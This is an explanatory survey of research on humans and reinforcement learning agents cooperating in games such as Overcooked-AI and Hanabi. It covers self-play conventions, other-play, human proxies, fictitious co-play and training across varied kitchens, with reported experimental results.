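# People and reinforcement learning agents working together: how the design of the interaction affects results, control and understanding

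## What does it mean for people and learning agents to work together?

A person and a learning agent work together when both act in the same task and the outcome depends on what each of them does. The agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot's body, trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use this training for driving, robot control and resource management. In many of these jobs a person stays involved, for example as a driver with a hand on the wheel or an operator who can reject the agent's proposals. Researchers study how well such pairs perform, which of the two determines an action, and how the arrangement affects the person's understanding and judgement. Much of this research uses games, which have a score and fixed rules and allow many people to play under the same conditions.

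### One kitchen, two cooks

The most used of these games is Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a commercial video game about restaurant kitchens. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. Two cooks move around a small grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while it cooks, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivered soup earns both cooks the same 20 points. At every time step a cook can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", which does whatever the tile in front allows, such as taking an onion from a dispenser or setting it on a counter. The dispensers never run out. If two cooks try to enter the same cell, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024). In the original experiments,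 a game with an agent lasts 400 time steps.

Suppose a program controls one of the cooks. The state is the full situation at a given moment (where the cooks stand, what they hold, how many onions each pot contains). The points are the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network that takes an encoding of the kitchen and outputs a probability for each of the six actions.

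A reinforcement learning agent learns only from reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) contrasts this with supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the correct answer. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the two main types of reinforcement learning method in detail. Value-based methods estimate how much future reward each action will bring and derive the policy from those estimates. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly to raise the expected reward.

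In the kitchen, the reward comes only after the whole chain of onions, pot, dish and delivery. An untrained agent acting at random will rarely complete that chain, so it has little to learn from. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave small extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced them to zero during training.

If a program controls the second cook as well, the problem becomes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents act, and usually learn, in the same environment. It is cooperative if they all share one reward. Each cook's best move now depends on the other cook, and Carroll and colleagues describe a scene in which this can go wrong. A person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that is not yet full. The person can get onions to the pots faster, and the agent can reach the serving area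 faster, so the best plan is for the person to add an onion and the agent to deliver the soup. But the person seems to be going for a dish. If the agent's policy assumes a perfect partner, the agent keeps heading for its own dish dispenser, and both cooks go after the same soup while neither fills the other pot.

### The formal model

Researchers write down cooperative tasks of this sort as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato gives it as a list of nine components, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

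- I is the set of agents. The kitchen has two.
- S is the set of states, together with the probabilities of the possible starting states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. The actions that all agents take at one time step make up the joint action **a**.
- T gives the transition probabilities Pr(s′ | s, **a**): the chance that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
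- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and the function O gives the chance Pr(**o** | **a**, s′) of each combination of observations after a step.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps until the end, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Below 1, it makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' joint action. The process is decentralised because each agent acts using only its own observations, and partially observable because those observations may leave out part of the state.

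An agent that cannot see everything has reason to remember. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) therefore gives the probability of each action after a history hᵢ of its own past actions and observations. The policies of all agents together form the joint policy π, and its worth is the expected return, the average over many games of the discounted rewards up to the horizon:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest J, which is hard because even a small game has a huge number of possible policies. Take two agents with two actions and two possible observations each, in a game of five steps. Each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different observation histories, so it has 2³¹ possible deterministic policies, about two billion. The pair has 2⁶² joint policies, more than four billion billion. Learning methods sample games and improve a policy step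 by step instead of searching through every policy.

Working together is simpler when everyone sees the whole state, as players do in the original Overcooked-AI (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025, *OvercookedV2*). Each cook can in principle work out every best joint plan from the current state, without any memory. Two cooks who do so will fail only if they pick incompatible plans, but this can easily happen when they are strangers.

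### When one of the agents is a person

A designer who trains both cooks sets both policies, πₐ for the agent and πₕ for its partner, and can look for the pair with the highest return. When a person plays the second cook, the designer can set only πₐ. The person still has a policy, in that they act in some way in each situation, but nobody can inspect it directly or train the person at will. Carroll and colleagues trained one group of their agents for 5 to 11 million time steps per layout, the equivalent of at least 12,500 full games. They recorded people playing with people for about 18,000 time steps per layout.

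The usual way forward is to count the person as part of the environment. If a is the agent's action and b the person's, the kitchen as the agent meets it changes according to

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b πₕ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

For each action the person might take, the formula multiplies the chance that they take it by the chance that it leads to s′, then adds up the results. This turns a two-agent problem into an ordinary single-agent one, provided that someone supplies πₕ. For πₕ, Carroll and colleagues used a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play and used in place of a person.

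An agent can also train with a partner population, which is a set of simulated partners. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), each training game begins with a partner drawn at random from this set, and the agent learns to maximize average return across all the partners. Everyone can see the kitchen, but the partner's policy is hidden, so the agent has to infer it from the partner's actions over time rather than from a single state.

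A person may also have a private goal. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) takes turns with a person on a building task in which each has a target that the other cannot see. It keeps a probability b(g) for every target g that the person might have, and after each of the person's turns revises it by Bayes' rule:

new b(g) ∝ q(e | g) · b(g)

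Here, e is what the person just did or wrote, and q is a model of how someone with goal g would behave. The robot therefore needs a model of the person before it can infer their goal, which leaves much the same gap as before.

Two further assumptions fit people badly. The first is the Dec-POMDP's assumption that everyone has the same reward, when people care about things that the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes, in a version of the game that offers both. The second is that a proxy with a fixed policy can represent a person, when people learn, often within a single game. Carroll and colleagues knew this when they modelled the person as fixed, and they named partners that learn as future work.

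Self-play trains an agent alongside copies of itself. The copies tend to settle on a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, which succeeds only if all partners follow it. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to test whether they depend on such a convention. Zero-shot coordination means working well, from the first encounter, with a partner not met in training. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses this term only for partners that come from the same training algorithm, and uses "ad-hoc teamplay" when the partner may be anyone, including a person. Research with human players more often uses "zero-shot coordination" in the wider sense.

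### Five kitchens and a card game

Overcooked-AI comes with five standard layouts, and Carroll and colleagues designed most of them to make a particular kind of coordination difficult.

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to different things, as in the scene with the soup and the half-filled pot, and rewards a division of labour that uses this.
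- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel between opposite corners, so they have to agree on a direction.
- Forced Coordination rules out collisions, but neither cook can serve a soup without the other.
- Counter Circuit has a long way round and a shortcut that is easy to miss: passing onions across the counter.

Both cooks see everything in all of these kitchens, so neither has to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues added hidden information in OvercookedV2. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses an OvercookedV2 layout in which only one cook sees the recipe, and the other has to infer the dish from the ingredients the partner carries and puts in the pot.

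Hidden information is the whole point of Hanabi, a card game for two to five players that Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed as a test for AI. Players see the others' cards but not their own. The deck holds 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. Together the players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player does one of three things:

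- give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and costs one of eight information tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card without being sure what it is. A card that does not fit costs the team one of three lives.

Every card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25, and a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

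Bard and colleagues calculate that players can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to tell one another both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need. Good players therefore read more into a hint than it literally contains. A player told only that one of their cards is red can infer that it is probably playable, because the partner would otherwise have had little reason to mention it. These inferences become conventions, and players on the website hanab.live share a large written collection of them. Overcooked-AI mostly involves movement, timing and dividing up tasks, whereas a Hanabi player has to work out why the partner acted, and a wrong guess about the partner's habits can lose the team a life.

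### What a designer can change

The choice of training partners is the design choice closest to the mathematics. An agent can train with copies of itself, a varied population of partners, or proxies for people built from human data.

Who determines the actions also varies. In both games, each player fully controls one cook or one hand of cards. Under shared autonomy, a person's input and an agent's policy jointly determine each action, as when an agent corrects a person's joystick commands to a robot arm. An agent can also give advice and leave the action to the person. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods in this area into five groups: shared autonomy, explanation of the agent's policy, feedback from people, demonstrations by people, and questions that the agent asks people. The last three mainly concern how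 a person teaches the agent.

A designer can change what the person sees and hears about the agent without retraining it. The interface in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* draws arrows on the kitchen floor to show where the agent will probably go next. The designer can also change the instructions. Players in *CooT* (2025) read which keys to press and how to make a soup, then played a warm-up game that did not count.

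The number of participants can also vary. One person may work with one agent or several, or an agent may join a group of people. Finally, the person may or may not get feedback. The *CooT* players could see their score and the remaining time throughout. When an agent gives advice, a person may never find out whether following it was right, and then has little chance to learn when to follow it.

### What researchers measure

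The obvious measure is the team's score, such as points over 400 time steps in the kitchen game or cards on the stacks in Hanabi. Some studies define their own scores. In the reconnaissance game of *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), a team earned 10 points for each target it identified and lost 400 if the human player's craft was destroyed. A score needs a baseline, since a fast agent can do well while ignoring its partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compares the scores of its pairs with those of a person playing alone and a person playing with a human expert.

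In the same study, players rated their partners on a seven-point scale. Ratings show which partners people like to work with, as do choices between partners when a study offers them, but those partners may not be the ones that score best.

Measuring understanding requires other methods. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's working idea of what the agent can do and will do next. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* tested participants' mental models with a short quiz on what the agent would do in a given situation. Every minute during play, participants also answered questions about where they and the agent were and how much health each had left, a standard check on whether someone is keeping track of events.

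The last group of measures concerns the person's own decisions, mainly reliance, which is how much a person acts on an agent's advice or leaves work to it. Researchers count how often people agree with the advice and how often they switch to it after first deciding otherwise. To judge whether people were right to follow the advice, researchers also need to know which advice was correct. They can then separate over-reliance (following bad advice) from under-reliance (rejecting good advice). Trust ratings cannot replace measures of reliance, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), because people can express high trust in a system without relying on it appropriately. Conversely, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes people who rely on an agent they do not trust, for instance out of obedience to authority.

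A person may do better with an AI system than alone, but this doesn't show that the partnership was worth having. Synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone, so a study that claims synergy must test the person, the system and the pair. Suppose a person gets 70 per cent of decisions right alone, the system gets 80 per cent, and the two together get 76 per cent. The person has improved by six percentage points, but the pair does four points worse than the system alone.

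## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people?

An agent trained in self-play can score highly with habits that only its copies share. A person who takes over the second cook doesn't have those habits, which causes problems when the agent needs the person to cooperate. Playing against an unfamiliar person is not a major obstacle, since self-play has also produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker.

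### How a habit becomes a convention

Two cooks in Coordination Ring can go round clockwise or counterclockwise, and either direction works if both take it. At the start of training, the agents move almost at random. They may happen to deliver a few more soups while both are going clockwise, and training then makes clockwise moves a little more likely. The partner is a copy, so it goes clockwise more often too. An agent that turns the other way now bumps into its partner and loses reward, which makes both agents favor clockwise even more. Another training run with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) may settle on the opposite direction and earn the same score.

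Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that self-play agents in one population preferred different directions. When an agent stood in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some of the policies favoured moving up, to go clockwise, and others favoured moving right. The agents disagreed even though they had trained in many different kitchens.

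Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return:

π* = argmax J(π¹, π²)

Here π¹ and π² are the policies of the two players. Several joint policies may reach the maximum, and the formula does not favour one whose individual policies also work with unfamiliar partners. The number of candidates can grow quickly. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which four agents start at the centre of a small grid and have to cover four goals, one each. There are 24 ways to assign agents to goals. Self-play teams scored an average of 990 points, but an agent placed with partners from another training run scored 77.

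### Why competition is more forgiving

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a mistake by the person helps the agent. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show how this differs from cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent takes a branch where it would get 3 points against a perfect opponent. The opponent errs, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent takes the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays perfectly. The partner errs, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

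Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two training runs each find an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Combining the first player's policy from one run with the second player's policy from the other always gives an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, but not always in a cooperative game. For example, it can be an equilibrium for both players to circle clockwise or for both to circle counterclockwise, but they collide if they circle in opposite directions.

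Conventions used to communicate are even harder for a newcomer. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that had learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell the partner that the newest card was playable. A human partner could not guess that the hint meant this.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game with a single move. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward; otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

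A self-play agent settles on one of the nine, since its copy always makes the same choice and 1.0 is more than 0.9. A second agent, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine, and has no reason to land on the same one. The two match with probability 1/9, so they can expect

1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11

If both players had chosen the odd lever, they would have received 0.9 every time. Over 30 training runs, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents earned the full 1.0 when paired with themselves but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. The odd lever is the only one that two strangers can both single out, but self-play would never pick it because every other lever pays more.

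Hu and colleagues proposed a different training objective, other-play:

π* = argmax E[J(π¹, φ(π²))], with φ drawn at random from Φ

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ relabels the states, actions and observations in a way that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways to shuffle the nine equal levers. An agent that always chooses the third lever now meets a partner that may choose any of the nine, and expects 1/9. The odd lever has no equal to swap places with, so an agent that chooses it still gets 0.9. If both players choose the odd lever with probability p and otherwise one of the nine, the objective comes to

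0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is largest at p = 1, where the agent always takes the odd lever.

Training differs little from ordinary self-play. At the start of each game, the program randomly relabels the game for each agent, so the two play the same game under different labels. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the card colours. One agent's red may be the other's blue, so the agents gain nothing by giving red a private meaning.

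However, someone has to supply the symmetries, which is easy for card colours but much harder for a kitchen or a road. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, call this requirement the method's big drawback. They note that an existing algorithm for learning symmetries finds only approximate ones and may miss some.

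When several incompatible policies share the highest value of its objective, other-play also does not choose consistently between them, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but were dissatisfied with this solution because zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary agreements.

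Hu and colleagues' proof that other-play is the best choice assumes that the partner's designer uses it too, and that labels mean nothing to either side. But people use labels all the time. If one of the nine equal levers were painted red, two strangers might well both choose it and earn 1.0, while an other-play agent that treated the nine as interchangeable would choose the lever worth 0.9.

### Other-play in Hanabi

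Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the seed. Plain self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 with one another (cross-play). Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Adding a training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, without other-play's relabelling, gave a slightly higher cross-play score of 17.65. Combining other-play with this task raised the score to 22.07.

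Shuffling the colours did not remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after shuffling because the code treats every colour alike.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, and two different people played each deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent, though the researchers let these teams keep their points. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

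The test was small, with one agent of each kind and 20 games per agent, but the difference was large. The self-play agent was also a fairly strong baseline, scoring 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. An agent can therefore do well with separately trained agents and still do badly with people.

### Training with an imitation of a person

Carroll and colleagues had taken another route in 2019. Instead of removing arbitrary habits, they gave the agent a partner with human ones.

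The researchers recorded pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, playing games of about 1,200 time steps. They discarded incomplete games and those that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per layout. They split these randomly into two sets and trained a human proxy on each by behaviour cloning. The model receives a description of the kitchen, such as the distance to the nearest onion or ready pot, and learns to give a high probability to the action the recorded person took. The models sometimes walked into each other endlessly, so the researchers added a rule that made a model act at random after three time steps in the same position.

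One proxy served as a training partner and the other stood in for a person in tests, so no agent was tested with the model it had trained with. On every layout except Forced Coordination, the proxy-trained agent began in self-play and gradually switched to training with the proxy. Without this step, agents often never learned to cook, and the proxy earned the points.

Carroll and colleagues compared the proxy-trained agent with a self-play agent and with one from a group of three that had trained together. Both did very well with their own training partners, but with the test proxy they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The proxy-trained agent did clearly better than both with the test proxy.

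Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with only one of the three agents. The proxy-trained agent scored higher than both others on three layouts and about level with the better of them on the other two. The researchers' account of the differences between layouts is partly guesswork:

- In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the proxy imitated people well, and the agent trained with it even outscored pairs of people.
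- In Asymmetric Advantages, the same was true from one starting position. From the other, training had gone badly and the agent left most of the work to its partner.
- In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the proxy was a poor imitation, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong partner.

The self-play agents failed because of their habits. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring they kept colliding with people who went the other way, until the person gave in.

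Overall, the advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but only after the researchers removed 41 games, many of them because the person was watching the agent or getting in its way instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). An agent may also have to work with people who test its limits, so the result is weaker than the simulations suggested.

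### What a proxy leaves out

Behaviour cloning needs recordings of people, and Carroll and colleagues needed a separate set for each layout. A proxy can copy only the strategies in those recordings. If few pairs passed onions across the counter in Counter Circuit, an agent trained with the proxy gets little practice at receiving them. The recordings also show people playing with other people, so an agent may create situations that none of them contains. In those situations, the proxy's behaviour has little to do with what a person would do. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring games, so the proxy did not learn from the weakest players.

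In Cramped Room, people worked out that the self-play agent would take only one route to the serving area, and they kept out of its way. The proxy could not learn to do this because its policy was fixed. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this difference is why the self-play agent did less badly with people than with the proxy.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the human data. A proxy behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so its partner practises in a wider range of situations, and that alone might help. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because the agent trained in a group of three had the same problems as self-play, but three agents offer little variety. They also guessed that self-play might do better if one agent trained on many layouts, and *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) later reported that this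 kind of training succeeded with people.

Researchers still use the 2019 recordings. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues built their proxies from them, using 9 to 14 games per layout for training and 3 to 5 for the proxy that served as the test partner. A high score with such a proxy shows that an agent can work with an imitation of a few players.

### Where self-play still does well

Self-play remains a standard baseline, and its results depend heavily on the kitchen layout. Kang and colleagues trained ten self-play agents for each layout and paired them with one another.

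| Layout | Score with own copy | Score with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 |

In one comparison of seven methods, self-play had the highest cross-play score in Asymmetric Advantages, although its lead over the study's own method was within the spread between runs. Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores in that layout or in Cramped Room. In Forced Coordination, some of their pairs did not deliver a single soup on average. These failures disappeared when the researchers widened the range of states that agents met in training, so part of what looks like a clash of conventions may come from agents meeting unfamiliar states.

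People were harder for the agents to work with. Forty participants played one-minute games with agents from all seven methods. Kang and colleagues' method, which trains an agent with deliberately varied partners, did best on every layout, including Asymmetric Advantages. Across the layouts, pairs made an average of 1.2 deliveries per game with the self-play agent and 2.9 with Kang and colleagues' agent.

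Increasing the entropy bonus used in many training methods may narrow the gap between agents. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. Forkel and colleagues proved, for an idealised form of training, that a large enough bonus makes every run end in the same policy, whatever its starting point. They illustrate this with a two-player game in which each player chooses one of three options. If both choose the first, or both the second, each gets 2. If one chooses the first and the other the second, each gets −2. If either chooses the third, each gets 1. With a small bonus, runs split between the first two options, and agents from separate runs average 0 when paired. With a large bonus, every run favours the third option and these pairs get 1 each, provided that the agents always take their most probable action after training.

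With this recipe, ordinary self-play reached nearly perfect cross-play scores in Hanabi, higher than those of the specialised methods, including other-play. Forkel and colleagues used a bonus coefficient of 0.05 in Hanabi, and in Overcooked-AI cross-play could still improve at 0.50. Kang and colleagues used 0.01, so self-play may be able to do better than their table shows. But the recipe does not work in every game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree also made them play extremely badly. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports very low cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit even for self-play with high entropy, though the bonus helped in smaller versions of Hanabi.

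These entropy results all come from agents playing with other agents. Hu and colleagues' self-play agent also did well in that kind of test, but it then did poorly with players from a board game club.

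## Which training methods produce agents that work with strangers?

Most methods that improve on self-play give the agent more varied practice by changing its partners, the kitchens it trains in, or both. A fixed habit then stops working, and the agent has to respond to what its partner is doing. The methods differ in where the variety comes from and what it takes to produce, and some kinds of variety do not help.

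### Fictitious co-play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent that could work with people without having trained on recordings of them. Their method, fictitious co-play (FCP), has two stages.

In the first stage, 32 agents train in self-play. They differ only in their random seed, which is enough for some to settle on different conventions. The program saves a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches about half its final reward, and at the end of training. This gives 96 partners of very different skill and requires no extra training.

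The program then freezes these partners and trains a new agent as a best response to them, with the highest possible average return across the population. Without freezing, the partners would adapt to the new agent, and the group could drift towards a shared convention. Strouse and colleagues also tested population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs and tend to end up playing alike.

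To find out which differences between partners mattered, the researchers removed the early copies, varied the design of the partners' neural networks, or did both. They measured average deliveries in games of 540 time steps.

| Training partners | With a human proxy | With a mixed set of new self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three saved copies | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
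| Fully trained copies only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained copies only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three saved copies, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Differences in skill among the partners helped most, and varying the networks added nothing once the early copies were included. The number of partners mattered less. With the early copies, four self-play runs were enough to reach 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, far more than 32 runs reached without them. Going from 32 runs to 128 raised deliveries only from 10.6 to 10.8, which is within the spread between seeds.

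Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens. People delivered more soups with the FCP agent than with agents trained through self-play, population play or play with a human proxy (p < 0.001 in each case). They also preferred the FCP agent to all three, although its lead over the proxy-trained agent was narrow (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent used both about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

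However, the proxy-trained agent relied on little human data. The researchers recorded five games per layout and split them between the training proxy and the test proxy. Their result shows that an agent can work well with people without human data, but not that such data is useless. They suggested combining the two approaches. They also warned that FCP may produce poor partners if people approach a task in a way that its score does not reflect.

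### Choosing how partners differ

FCP leaves the conventions in the population to chance. Most of the 32 runs might happen to go clockwise, and Strouse and colleagues thought that more complex games could require an unrealistically large population. Maximum-entropy population-based training (MEP) therefore rewards variety directly. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the partners train to maximize the sum over the game of

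r + α · H(π̄)

Here r is the ordinary reward, π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies, H is entropy, and α sets the size of the bonus. If half the partners always turn left at a corner and half always turn right, the average policy is evenly split and the bonus is large. The agent then trains with the finished population, as in FCP.

The bonus has a weakness, which becomes clear when the entropy is split into two parts:

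H(π̄) = average entropy of the single policies + disagreement between them

Suppose that every partner chooses left or right at random with equal probability. The average policy is still evenly split, so the bonus is the same as before, but it now comes entirely from each partner's randomness rather than from differences between partners. An agent that trains with them does not learn that a partner may consistently prefer one side.

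GAMMA, a method from 2024, instead learns to generate partners by training a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves, on recorded games. One half compresses a partner's behaviour into a short list of numbers (16 in Kang and colleagues' version). The other half turns such a list and the current state into actions. Drawing new lists can create partners that were not in the recordings.

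Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, apply a related idea to recordings of people. Their model, MIMIC, is meant to reproduce the variety of human behaviour that simpler imitation misses. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, first describes the different behaviours in the recordings. A second model learns to generate similar descriptions in compressed form from recent play, and the policy chooses actions based on the situation and the current description. A designer can also enter a description to get a particular style of play. In Overcooked-AI, MIMIC agents earned more points than agents from other imitation methods, but they were tested with human proxies rather than people.

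The newer ways to build a population do not clearly beat FCP. When Kang and colleagues ran FCP, MEP and GAMMA themselves, FCP had the highest cross-play score on all five layouts. But people did best with MEP agents, averaging 2.1 deliveries per game as a pair, compared with 1.4 with FCP or GAMMA agents. Cross-play was therefore a poor guide to results with people. The comparison also depends on the settings, since Kang and colleagues gave MEP only four partners and trained FCP agents for 30 million steps, whereas Strouse and colleagues had used a billion.

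### Changing the kitchen instead

FCP, MEP and GAMMA normally train an agent for a single kitchen layout, and the agent may be useless if someone moves the pots. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* proposes the opposite approach, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), in which the agent trains only with a copy of itself but the kitchen changes from game to game.

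The first test of CEC used a much smaller game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents learn a fixed assignment, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and fail with a partner that learned the reverse. An FCP agent can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails when the squares move. CEC agents trained with random starting points and random green squares, but never on the standard arrangement. When separately trained CEC agents were paired on that arrangement, they scored 0.931 on a normalised scale, close to the 0.955 that perfect responses to the partner would earn.

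Training in many different kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners. According to the researchers, an agent trained in one fixed kitchen can memorise movements, such as going to the third cell from the left and interacting. No such sequence works in every kitchen, so a CEC agent has to learn the structure of the task: find onions, fill a pot, deliver the soup, and keep out of the other cook's way. Private conventions that depend on one kitchen's layout also stop being useful.

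For Overcooked-AI, the researchers wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the pots, dispensers and serving areas at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens in which the players can complete the task. The five standard kitchens never appear in training, but their walls do, so the test mainly varies the positions of the objects. Training did not succeed unless the agents had memory of the game so far.

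In the standard kitchens, CEC agents had higher cross-play scores than agents that had trained there with FCP or Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T). E3T is a variant of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions. In 100 other kitchens that none of the agents had seen, the FCP and E3T agents scored zero.

Eighty people then played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, 40 in each. They scored higher with CEC agents than with FCP agents (p < 0.001), and higher still with E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. But they rated the CEC agents as more adaptive and less frustrating, and collided with them least often. The researchers suspect that CEC agents lose points because they give way even to people who are playing badly.

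A CEC agent can also specialise. After a further 100 million training steps in one standard kitchen, its cross-play score there rose substantially, but it did worse in unfamiliar kitchens.

### Varying both partners and kitchens

Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches in cross-environment co-play (CECP). In the formulas below, S(π, p; m) is the expected score when agent π plays with partner p in kitchen m. E is an average over the training partners in the population P, the training kitchens in the set M, or both, as marked beneath it.

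| Method | What training maximises | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | E over p in P of S(π, p; m₀) | The partner, in one fixed kitchen m₀ |
| CEC | E over m in M of S(π, π; m) | The kitchen, with the agent's own copy as partner |
| CECP | E over m in M and p in P of S(π, p; m) | The partner and the kitchen |

The agent π appears twice in the CEC formula because it trains with a copy of itself, so training does not penalize a habit that works in every kitchen as long as the copy shares it. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in a foraging game. Two agents move on a grid with two goals, and they earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. A rule such as "go to the goal further to the left" would work wherever the goals are, so moving them would not discourage it. But an agent with this rule would fail with a partner that always goes to the goal on the right.

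CEC agents did well with new goal positions when the partner was familiar, but their score fell with a new partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as CECP agents. Self-play and FCP agents failed whenever the goals were in new positions.

For Overcooked-AI, CECP first trains self-play agents across many random kitchens. It uses six of them as partners, each saved at an early, a middle and a late stage of training. It then freezes these partners and trains the final agent with a random partner in a random kitchen.

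Practice this varied makes learning harder, so Zhang and colleagues added a second task. The network condenses the game so far into an internal representation z, and uses z and the agent's own action to predict the next state. Training maximises

J − λ · L, with L = E[−log p(next state | z, own action)]

J is the average score from the table, L is the prediction error, and λ sets how much the error counts. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent can predict it well only if z contains information about the partner. When the researchers removed this prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

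A simple classifier could predict from z whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. This did not work with the internal state of a CEC agent. In games with people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much experience the players said they had with Overcooked.

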